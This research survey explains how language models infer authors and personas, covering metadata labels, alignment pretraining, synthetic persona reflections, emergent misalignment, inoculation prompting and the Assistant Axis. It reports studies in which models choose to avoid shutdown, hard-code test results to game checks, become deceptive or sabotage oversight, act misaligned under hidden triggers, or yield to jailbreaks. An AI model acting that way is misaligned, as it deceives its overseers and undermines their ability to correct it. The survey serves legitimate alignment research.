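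They assume that the effect of costs is simply added to the price and that costs more than *k* steps apart are unrelated. An older part of the record, *h*(*t* − *k*), then says nothing about today's costs but still helps to predict the current situation. They look for a policy π that satisfies

average of [*a*(*t*) − π(*h*(*t*))], given *h*(*t* − *k*) = 0

The policy must match the recorded prices on average across all cases with the same older history. The unseen costs cancel out in that average, leaving the experts' own decisions.

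In a simulated ticket market and three robot tasks, the method outperformed both ordinary imitation and a method that handled only the unseen noise. Its advantage in the ticket market almost disappeared when the noise lasted 20 steps, because history that old reveals little about current demand.

The method works from recordings alone, but it does not fully solve the problem of the two boxes. It aims for a policy that matches the expert's average decision given the whole history, including past actions. When the learner later acts for itself, that history contains its own actions, which the policy still treats as the expert's.

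### Signs of self-delusion in language models

Some language models repeat themselves much as the imitator at the machine did. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that Gemma2 2B, a small model, kept choosing the action that appeared most often in its context, even when the reward was low. The 27B version mostly avoided this but settled too early on whichever action had given the best reward so far. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that training on expert play and reinforcement learning both improved average results, but made models more likely to stop exploring too soon and fail early.

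Models working on long tasks can also make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, according to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). Telling them to check their work did not fix this, but hiding older steps reduced it. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarizes the same research as finding that the effect did not depend on model size and disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

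In conversations, the hidden variable is often what the user wants. According to *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), each reply contains the model's interpretation of the task at that point, and this interpretation can mislead the model after the user has clarified the task. Huang, Choshen and colleagues looked for such effects in 150 real conversations in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026). They had GPT-5.2 write 729 replies, and another model judged that 14% of these wrongly carried something over from earlier replies. The most common error was sticking to an earlier interpretation of the task despite the user's latest instruction.

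When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 flagged cases they retested disappeared. The content of the replies therefore seems to matter more than their length. But they retested only flagged cases, and some of those might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, ran a more controlled test with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. It solved 90.2% of a set of maths problems when it received each one whole, and 87.4% when the same information came in pieces within one message. When the same pieces came in separate messages, with the model replying after each, it solved 65.9%. Most of the loss therefore came from the exchange itself, in which the model's early replies often contained guesses.

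Adding a wrong answer to complete problems lowered accuracy to 63.1% when the answer appeared as a hint from the user, and to 33.0% when it appeared as the model's own earlier solution. We would expect this difference if the model gave its own output too much weight. However, the two versions also differed in format, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who wrote the answer.

The remedy resembles counterfactual teaching. A fixed copy of the model is given the whole problem, while the copy in training is given only the conversation and generates an answer. At each word, training moves the second copy's predictions towards those of the first. This raised accuracy from 65.9% to 82.5% on problems split across separate messages, without reducing it on whole problems. When the wrong answer was presented as the model's own solution, accuracy was 89.3%. The training used only maths, but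 average scores on five other kinds of task, also split across messages, rose from 36.9 to 49.8.

The first copy of the model can act as the expert because the user eventually states the whole task. If a user never says what they want, no copy has the full request to teach from. Lin and colleagues also train the model only on its final answer, so their method does not teach it to ask a question or wait before guessing when information is missing.

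## Marking and changing the sources in training data

Developers can also change the training data so that a model has less to infer about who wrote the data. They can label each document with its source, which helps the model identify where a particular text came from. They can also add and remove documents to change which authors the model learns from. This changes the model's prior, which is what it predicts before it has read any text.

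### Web addresses as labels

Text collected from the web usually comes with an address, which can serve as a label with little extra work. Suppose that all the walkers from one town are left-seekers, all those from another are right-seekers, and each record of a walk begins with the name of the town. A model trained on these records can predict that a left-seeker's first turn will be left with a probability of 0.73. Without the town's name, it would have to start at 0.5, and even after three left turns its best estimate of the probability of another would be only 0.71.

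The label also helps during training. It assigns each walk to a kind of walker, as the E-step does in the sorting methods, so every walk improves the model's predictions for the right kind.

The drawback is that a model trained only on records that name the town may predict poorly when the name is missing, because it never had to infer the town from the turns. After three left turns and no name, it might still predict left half the time. Training on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled records reduces this risk, because the model has to learn to predict both with and without the name.

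Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put web addresses in front of documents for most of training and left them out at the end so that the model would also work on plain text. Higuchi and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested source labels on artificial text generated by grammars, which are sets of rules for building sequences. Training with labels helped when a later, unlabelled prompt was long enough to reveal its source, and hurt when the prompt was too short.

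A web address is a rough identity label because it identifies the site rather than the writer. The genuine and fake reviews on Sephora's website would all have the same address.

### Learning which sources to trust

A label can also affect how much a model learns from a document. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on facts about 4,000 famous people, replacing each name with a random string, or alias. Some documents were definitions linking an alias to a name, such as "xyz Cleopatra", and others were questions and answers about the person, such as what xyz did (queen). Each definition began with a tag, another random string.

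The training had two stages:

- In the first stage, definitions with tag A agreed with the answers in other documents, while definitions with tag B contradicted them.
- In the second stage, the model received definitions of new aliases, without any questions or answers. All these definitions were correct, whichever tag they had.

The model then answered questions about the new aliases. It did better on those defined with tag A, so it had made more use of definitions from the previously reliable source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as small but significant. The gap was much larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias than when they asked about the person's life.

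Several controls rule out simpler explanations. The tags were different random strings in each of the 20 runs, so they had no meaning from pretraining. The model learned to predict definitions equally well with either tag, so the difference lay in how it used the definitions afterwards. When half the definitions with each tag were correct in the first stage, the tag made no difference.

When the tags were right about 95% of the time, the model used false definitions with tag A more than true ones with tag B, even though its training data included answers that showed which definitions were true. A source that is usually reliable could therefore mislead a model even when other documents contradict it.

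The second stage also included definitions with a new, third tag. When asked for the names, the model did better on these than on definitions with tag A. The first stage may have reduced the model's reliance on tag B more than it increased its reliance on tag A, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain the result. In a version that combined the two stages, the model made more use of tag A than of the new tag.

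They discuss two possible mechanisms. The first concerns gradients, the directions in which training examples push a model's parameters. After the first stage, the gradients from a definition and from the answers to questions about its alias were more similar when the definition had tag A than when it had tag B. Learning a new definition with tag A would then also improve the answers. Larger training batches should weaken this effect, and they did, but they also reduced overall performance, so the evidence is not conclusive.

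The second possibility is that the model stores the two kinds of definition in different places and learns to retrieve mainly from one. While the model was answering a question about an alias, a probe could not detect which tag the alias had been defined with, so the model probably does not recall the tag and then decide whether to trust the definition.

The effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared, weakly, in a small transformer trained from scratch on a number puzzle, and in a network that classified images. All the datasets were artificial. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite a related experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which putting a fixed string before useful documents helped a model answer questions about them.

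The tags identify each source, and the model learns from other documents how reliable that source is. It does not learn why a source is unreliable, so it would not distinguish an honest author who makes mistakes from a liar. If a company describes its ingredients accurately, the model could also treat the company's praise of its own products as reliable.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

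Many texts in a pretraining corpus discuss AI, and some describe AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such texts affect how a model behaves when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then on another 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data, varying only the material about AI between models.

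They first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles and textbooks about AI safety. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown or making a successor model loyal to itself. For 2,671 of the questions, other language models wrote thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations, including news stories, research papers and science fiction. There were two sets of documents, one in which the AIs behaved well and one in which they behaved badly. Each set made up about 1% of the training data when it was used. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents.

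The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% is little evidence of a preference either way. The drop to 9% is much more informative, and the similar drop on the other questions shows that the model had not just memorized answers from the documents.

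This intervention changes the prior for one kind of character. The real proportions are unknown, but suppose a corpus contains 1,000 passages about an AI facing a shutdown, and the AI resists in 450 of them. A model that copied these proportions would resist 45% of the time. Adding 4,000 passages in which the AI cooperates would lower the share to 9%, while removing half of each kind would leave it at 45%. The added documents also explain why the AI rejected the alternative, so they contain some information about the goals of the AIs they describe, but none about the goals of the people who wrote the rest of the corpus.

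The difference persisted after all the models had the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model with well-behaved AI in its training data did so 9% of the time. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also scored better than the ordinary one after post-training, which would not be expected if the text had simply changed the model's prior. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

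Adding the documents late worked almost as well. A model trained on them only in the last 1% of its training, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on them throughout. The documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. They did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples starts to misbehave more widely.

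### Writing a new author into the data

Tice and colleagues added texts about AI. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead added an invented author's comments to pretraining documents. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on matters such as honesty, privacy and the use of power, and had a language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, write the comments in the first person as someone who held those values.

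The process had several steps:

- A classifier rated about 500 million documents for harm from 0 to 5. The researchers selected every document rated 3 or higher and a random sample of harmless text of the same total length, which together made up about 10% of the documents.
- For each selected document, the program picked a random point, and Qwen wrote a short reflection on the text before it, citing relevant articles of the constitution.
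- The program inserted the reflection at that point, after a special marker. The text after the reflection could not draw on it, so the model still learned to predict the original author's words from the original author's text.

The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training data. The marker is an identity label for the invented author, since everything directly after it comes from the same persona. The citations come close to goal labels, because they show the values behind each comment. The other authors in the corpus are unlabelled.

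Minder and colleagues pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Some had reflections in their pretraining data throughout, some only near the end, some in both periods and some not at all. All then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, in which Qwen wrote the assistant's answers with the same constitution.

In one test, the models had to pick which of four actions followed the constitution. The model with reflections throughout scored 66.7%, compared with 55.2% for an ordinary model. Another test used dilemmas that the reflections did not target, such as whether to report made-up results in a trial of a life-saving drug. The table shows the advantage, in percentage points, of having reflections throughout, for these models and for smaller ones trained on 100 billion tokens.

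| Compared with | Test | 1.7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reflections | Dilemmas | 2 | 18 |
| No reflections | Hard constitution questions | 6 | 18 |
| Reflections only near the end | Dilemmas | 4 | 19 |
| Reflections only near the end | Hard constitution questions | 7 | 14 |

All the models with reflections were also better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a model. Reflections near the end were enough for this improvement.

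The results on timing differ from those of Tice and colleagues, who found that late documents produced most of the benefit. The two studies used different data and tests, so the difference has many possible causes. One is that Tice and colleagues' documents described situations much like those in the questions, whereas the reflections had to influence choices in situations they never mentioned.

### Connecting the assistant to the new author

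Most of the benefit appeared only after post-training. Before that, the model with reflections throughout was 2.8 points better than the ordinary model on the dilemmas, and its lead on the constitution questions was not statistically significant.

The style of the post-training answers also mattered. When Minder and colleagues used the original answers from public datasets instead of Qwen's, most of the extra benefit on the dilemmas disappeared. For the model with reflections in both periods, the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 12% to 39%. In Bayesian terms, the reflections make a certain author available as a hypothesis, but post-training answers in a different style are evidence for a different author.

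Researchers tested whether the assistant drew on what the persona had learned in pretraining by removing every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. Across five such articles, the model with reflections throughout cited the missing article 21% as often as it did after full post-training. The ordinary model, which had never encountered the article, never cited it.

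They also tested the models without the marker, replacing it with ordinary "User" and "Assistant" headings and a few sample questions. All the models became much easier to jailbreak, and those with reflections lost the most resistance. But their choices on the dilemmas and constitution questions hardly changed. Refusing harmful requests therefore seems to depend much more on the familiar format than the preferences do.

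Further training on chemistry lessons weakened the preferences and the resistance to jailbreaks. The models with early reflections kept their lead on preferences. Mixing in 5% of the earlier safety examples restored most of what all the models had lost.

The new author was not better in every respect, since the ordinary model made the fewest misaligned choices on dilemmas about whether to resist human attempts to modify the AI. This may be because an author with firm values is less willing to let others change them, but Minder and colleagues do not test this explanation.

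### Removing documents

Filtering changes the prior by removing some authors or subjects rather than labelling them, and its effects depend on what is removed. Tice and colleagues' filter removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Adding good examples without filtering worked much better, and doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone. Adding examples may have worked better than filtering because the added documents often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, while the filtered model had hardly any examples of AIs in such situations.

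In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. This lowered accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to the random baseline, while preserving useful abilities. The purpose was to keep the model from learning certain facts, whoever wrote them, rather than to change whose aims it imitated.

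Minder and colleagues trained one model without the documents that their classifier had rated as harmful. This filtered model did not show the gains of the models with early reflections, but that is weak evidence that filtering is useless, and even weaker evidence that it makes models less safe. At the smaller scale, the filtered model scored 30% on the constitution questions and the ordinary model scored 26%, while guessing would score 25%. The classifier was also inaccurate. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked 975 documents with the highest harm rating, it confirmed that rating for only 2.7% and judged 61% to be harmless. Much of what the filter removed was therefore ordinary text, such as source code and safety data sheets.

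Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether a model benefits from learning harmful text. They kept the harmful documents and the reflections on them, but trained a small model to predict only the reflections. It scored close to the ordinary model on the constitution questions. The reflections seem to have worked better when the model also learned to predict the text they commented on.

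### Scale, synthetic text and narrow tests

These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the effects might shrink or disappear at larger scales. Minder and colleagues reply that the advantage of early reflections grew between their two model sizes. But two sizes can't establish a trend, and the larger model was also trained on five times as much data. Neither they nor Tice and colleagues had the resources to repeat their pretraining runs to measure chance variation.

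Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports that training larger models on synthetic documents based on Claude's constitution helped to reduce misaligned behaviour in tests unlike the training data. Most of these experiments started from Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models, so they support adding such documents late in training but do not show whether adding them from the beginning would be better.

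Both studies have evidence that the benefit comes from the content of the synthetic text rather than from its being clean and well written. Tice and colleagues used two sets of synthetic documents. Before post-training, models trained on one set made misaligned choices 9% of the time, and models trained on the other did so 51% of the time. When Minder and colleagues replaced the reflections with short summaries, a small model did about as well on the constitution questions as one trained with no added text. Reflections in the third person did no better, so the benefit seems to have depended on writing them in the first person, as the persona.

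Synthetic text also carries its generator's judgement into the training data. In Minder and colleagues' study, one model wrote both the reflections and the post-training answers. Six of the researchers reviewed 83 reflections and used their verdicts to adjust an AI judge, which then agreed with them about 80% of the time. The judge accepted 95.4% of Qwen's reflections on a test set. This quality control is reasonable, but it would probably miss an error if the researchers and the generator misread an article of the constitution in the same way. The method also leaves the choice of values to whoever writes the constitution.

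The tests are narrow too. Both studies measured preferences with multiple-choice questions, which show what a model predicts an assistant would choose, not what it would do over a long task with real tools. Minder and colleagues had to infer choices from the probabilities of the answer letters, because their models otherwise picked the first option about 95% of the time. They also found that only 42.8% of the risk labels in the published set of dilemmas were clearly correct, and used only those. The models ranked in the same order when scored with the original labels.

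The held-out questions and the untargeted dilemmas are a partial reply, since in both cases the models did better in situations they had not been trained on. The jailbreak tests also used freely written answers. But a model could pass all these tests by learning how a good assistant is expected to answer, and neither study shows whether the same preferences would guide a more capable model acting on its own.

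## From many authors to one assistant

A base model can continue text by almost any kind of author. Developers can turn it into a rough assistant by formatting the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having the model write the Assistant's part. One early version of this method put 14 sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before each question. Post-training adjusts the model's parameters to make the Assistant more likely to give the responses developers prefer in any dialogue.

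Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that this process mostly selects and refines a character that the model could already imitate. They credit the idea to Andreas and several others. Each training example consists of a prompt *x* and a response *y*. To predict what the example will teach, they ask what sort of character would respond to *x* with *y*, and expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, this is Bayes' rule again:

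*P*(character | *x*, *y*) ∝ *P*(character) × *P*(*y* | *x*, character)

A prompt changes these probabilities for one conversation, while training changes the probabilities that every later conversation starts with. Marks and colleagues consider the strict form somewhat too strong, but useful for predicting side effects. Suppose developers want the Assistant to keep its instructions secret. They could train it to say that it doesn't know its instructions, or that it can't share them. The first answer is a lie, so training on it should make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

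### Insecure code and wrong advice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They called this side effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not occur after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

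In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked each model 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When they asked a model trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Wrong advice in each subject caused more misalignment than insecure code did, while correct advice caused none.

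The effect was easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5%. This suggests that the first round of training did more to change which existing behaviour the model favoured than to build new behaviour.

Wang and colleagues then analysed GPT-4o's hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each state down into features that are active only some of the time. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked out ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it to the hidden state made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned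 models. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the tests showed no misalignment at that level.

Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. Someone who gives bad advice as a joke and someone who wants to hurt people may write the same words, so these models may have been imitating more than one kind of character.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

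### How a request changes the inferred motive

The educational examples contained insecure code too, so the code alone can't explain the difference. In Bayesian terms, the request changes how likely each kind of character is to write the code. Suppose the Assistant could be a careful helper, a careless programmer or a saboteur. The table shows how insecure code that nobody asked for would change the probability of each.

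| Character | Starting probability | Chance of writing insecure code | After one example | After five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful helper | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Careless programmer | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Saboteur | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

Now suppose the user asks for insecure code for a security class, and all three characters supply it 90% of the time. The likelihoods are equal, so the probabilities stay at 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 however many examples there are.

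In the table, the saboteur ends up more probable than the careless programmer only because saboteurs write insecure code more often. If both wrote it 40% of the time, carelessness would remain nine times as probable as sabotage. The persona account therefore predicts malice only if the vulnerabilities look deliberate.

Small differences would also affect an exact Bayesian learner. If the saboteur complied with the explicit request 95% of the time and the others 90%, the probability of a saboteur would reach 0.69 after 100 examples, and the original dataset had 6,000. Since explicit requests do protect real models, either the likelihoods are very close or training is less sensitive to small differences than Bayes' rule implies.

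### Asking for the bad behaviour

Two research teams turned this idea into a technique in October 2025, and both called it inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code. Each training conversation began with a system prompt (a standing instruction) that described the unwanted trait. The researchers removed the prompt before testing and collected 800 answers from each model.

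| What the training prompt said | Did it prevent broad misalignment? |
|---|---|
| The assistant is malicious and evil | Almost completely |
| The assistant's code often has a subtle error | Largely |
| Users often ask the assistant for code | No |
| A meaningless string | No |

The third prompt was worded much like the second but did not mention the error, so the difference in results came from describing the behaviour. The inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, but inoculation had stopped the habit from spreading to other subjects.

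Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt "explains away" the malice that a model would otherwise infer from the examples. Training without the prompt also caused some misalignment on a dataset with nothing harmful in it, in which the assistant expressed odd tastes such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The prompt about malice worked even on that dataset.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put the request in the user's message instead. In one experiment, the training answers were programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its result, a form of reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task). The added request was for code that would fail on most other inputs. Models trained with such requests later wrote more correct programs and fewer hacks than models trained without them. With two of the four requests, the trained models even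 did better than the original model, although every training answer was a hack.

If inoculation works by making bad answers expected, the requests that best elicit bad behaviour before training should also best protect against learning it. Wichers and colleagues checked five cases, and in four of them the correlation between elicitation and protection was between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, no request made the original model hack, yet inoculation still worked. The requests may have raised the probability of hacking by too little to show up in samples, or something else may have helped. The method was also sensitive to wording. In a test on flattery, changing "behave as if" to "respond as if" made one prompt much less effective.

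### Explanations without a persona

Inoculation may not require any inference about motives. Tan and colleagues also propose a more general mechanism: the prompt makes the training answers less surprising, so training changes the model's behaviour elsewhere less. They trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, under the prompt "You always speak in Spanish". It later answered in English, often in capitals. Speaking Spanish reveals no bad motive for the prompt to explain away, so this result favours the general mechanism.

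A model can also learn to confine the behaviour to contexts like those in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated models can look safe in standard tests but be as misaligned as unprotected models when a trigger is present. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training prompts contained an invented word. On one set of questions, misalignment was 0.21 without a cue and between 0.38 and 0.51 with three cues. Prompts that negated the training instruction often brought the behaviour back too. A character who misbehaves only on request would not misbehave in response to those prompts, so the model had partly learned to associate misbehaviour with a word.

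*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that suppressed behaviour returns more strongly when a prompt produces a hidden state close to the one in training. Hidden-state similarity predicted this return better than similarity in wording did. But the evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours in one family of models.

Emergent misalignment also has rival explanations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes it to narrow fine-tuning eroding a model's safety training. However, Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The erosion explanation would also have to account for why fine-tuning on secure code did not cause misalignment.

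Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) present a stronger challenge in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They recorded the hidden states of six models before fine-tuning and used them to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the training data drew the most harmful answers. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Changing only the format of the training data, for example by rewriting bad advice as code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

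Li and colleagues then instructed the original models to act evil. The average correlation was −0.08, compared with −0.75 for models fine-tuned on insecure code. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned models had not acquired a general evil persona.

These results rule out a complete switch to one evil character in every situation. They are weaker evidence against a Bayesian version, in which the choice of character depends on both the prompt and training. Distance predicts where misalignment will appear, but it doesn't explain why training on insecure code should produce villainy instead of careless mistakes. The features that Wang et al. and Vetter et al. found are better evidence on that question.

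### Detecting the active persona

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direct measure of how closely a model keeps to its usual character. They had three models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role under five instructions. They then averaged the hidden states for each role. The Assistant Axis is the average for the ordinary Assistant minus the average for all the roles. A model's position along this axis shows how Assistant-like its current hidden state is.

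When told to be an economist, Qwen 3 32B normally identified itself as a language model, but it claimed to have been born in São Paulo after Lu and colleagues steered it along the axis away from the Assistant. When they steered base models towards the Assistant end, the models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants. Post-training therefore seems to have built the Assistant partly from helpful human characters in the pretraining data.

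They also ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The user's latest message predicted the model's position well (*R*² between 0.53 and 0.77), but did not predict well how far it had moved since its previous reply. Drift may therefore depend more on the user's current request than on the model treating its own earlier replies as evidence of a new character. These causes are hard to separate because users also react to those replies.

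Models further from the Assistant along the axis were more likely to answer harmful requests, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon characters were about equally far from the Assistant, and only the demon was particularly harmful. Distance along the axis therefore shows that a model has left its usual character, but it doesn't show the new character's goals.

Lu and colleagues used the axis to limit drift. If *v* is the direction of the axis, with length one, and τ is the lowest position allowed, they change the hidden state *h* to

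*h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

With τ = 5, a state at position 3 moves up to 5, while a state at 6 stays at 6. Applying this to several layers reduced harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

### Steering through the posterior

Changing the hidden state requires access to the network. A prompt can also change a model's behaviour, by shifting the posterior over possible sources. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, use this to search for prompts that produce a chosen behaviour. If the model predicts as an ideal Bayesian would, the expected score of a prompt is

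Σ*ₖ* *P*(source *k* | prompt) × (average score of text from source *k*)

For example, suppose the score is the share of left turns, and half the sources are left-seekers and half are right-seekers. An empty prompt scores 0.50, and a prompt of three left turns scores 0.71.

Baker and colleagues first let the model generate text with no prompt and estimate its possible sources from that text. They can then search for prompts without running the model again, and reuse the same samples for any other behaviour. On small transformers trained on artificial sequences, the method sometimes clearly beat a standard search that calculates gradients through the network, but in other tests it did no better or did worse. Nobody knows the full set of sources behind a commercial assistant, so it is unclear whether the method would work there.

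Selecting a suitable persona may not be enough. In *R2A*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) told a model to act as an accountable professional, which improved its results on some tasks and worsened them on others. They say the model can fail by choosing the wrong approach, such as asking for more information when it already has enough, or by carrying out the right approach badly, such as asking about the wrong detail. Training the model both to choose an approach and to carry it out gave better results overall than the fixed instruction. They never observe the persona directly, so the results don't show that the network performs two separate steps.

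### Do the assistant's traits explain everything?

If the Assistant's traits fully explained the system's behaviour, developers could make the system safe by giving the Assistant good aims. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether those traits explain all of it. On one view, the network is a neutral simulator, and any aims belong to the characters it simulates. On the opposite view, the network has its own aims and uses the Assistant as a mask.

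An intermediate possibility is that training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. For example, a system trained to keep users engaged might learn to try different characters until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters had that goal. It could also deceive users without any character lying. If it were trained to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020.

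Marks and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that characters explain most of the behaviour:

- Outside the dialogue format, post-trained models usually continue text much as base models do. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a bare request for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file.
- Most internal features survive post-training. In one study, fewer than 1% were new.
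- When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model said the goal was making paperclips. This is a stock example from stories about dangerous AI, and post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded it.

They also argue that adapting an existing character is an easier way to meet the training objective than learning new aims from scratch.

Reinforcement learning is the main reason for doubt. Networks with no pretraining have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from rewards alone, so training can create goal-directed behaviour without a character to imitate. There are also signs that post-training affects more than what the Assistant says. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the Assistant likes (heads) and one it dislikes (tails). The model continued the user's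 message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave both outcomes about equal probability.

This result rules out the idea that a post-trained model is purely a predictor of text, since the Assistant's preferences don't affect how a coin lands. But the result can be explained without hidden aims, because the Assistant's preferences may have influenced the rest of the text.

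The evidence from reinforcement learning on language models is also mixed. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and it began to mention characters such as a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. A reward is a single number that carries little information about personality, so the character probably came from pretraining. In another experiment, they trained models to cheat on real coding tasks. The models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned, which fits a villainous persona less well.

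Marks and colleagues say their account did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. They expect that even more post-training could create more aims that belong to no character. A system that kept pursuing the same aim while its position on the Assistant Axis changed would be better evidence of such aims than any of these results.

### Four answers to "whose goals?"

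Even a complete account of the Assistant's character would leave open whose goals the system should serve. Suppose an employee of a cosmetics company asks the system to write a customer review saying that the company's cream cleared up their skin, without mentioning that they work there. The developer wants the system to write advertisements but not fake reviews.

| Whose goal | What they want | Where the evidence is |
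|---|---|---|
| The imitated author | To share a good experience, or to sell a cream | Reviews in the pretraining data |
| The assistant character | To help without deceiving shoppers | Post-training examples |
| The user | To sell the cream while posing as a customer | The conversation, if the user reveals it |
| The developer | To allow advertisements and prevent fake reviews | The developer's rules and instructions |

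A system that imitated the author would write a glowing review, which is also what the user wants. The assistant character might ask whether the user has tried the cream. The developer would prefer the system to offer an advertisement.

Better inference about authors would not reveal the developer's preference. Suppose a model assigns a 50% chance that the developer forbids fake reviews. People who knew nothing of the developer's rules wrote the reviews in its pretraining data, so those reviews are equally likely whether or not the developer forbids fake ones. Even after correctly inferring the motive behind each of a million reviews, the model should still assign a 50% chance.

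Post-training examples are better evidence of what the developer wants, because the developer chose or rewarded them, but they can still be misleading. In the coding experiment by Wichers and colleagues, every training answer was a hack, although the researchers wanted working programs. Inoculation makes the mismatch larger because the prompts contain requests for behaviour that the developer hopes to prevent. A model that took those requests at face value would infer the opposite of what the developer wants.

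The developer's intention may also conflict with the user's interests. A developer who trains for engagement may want a conversation to continue when the user would be better off sleeping. Even a system that correctly inferred what the developer wants and what is good for the user would need a rule for choosing between them.
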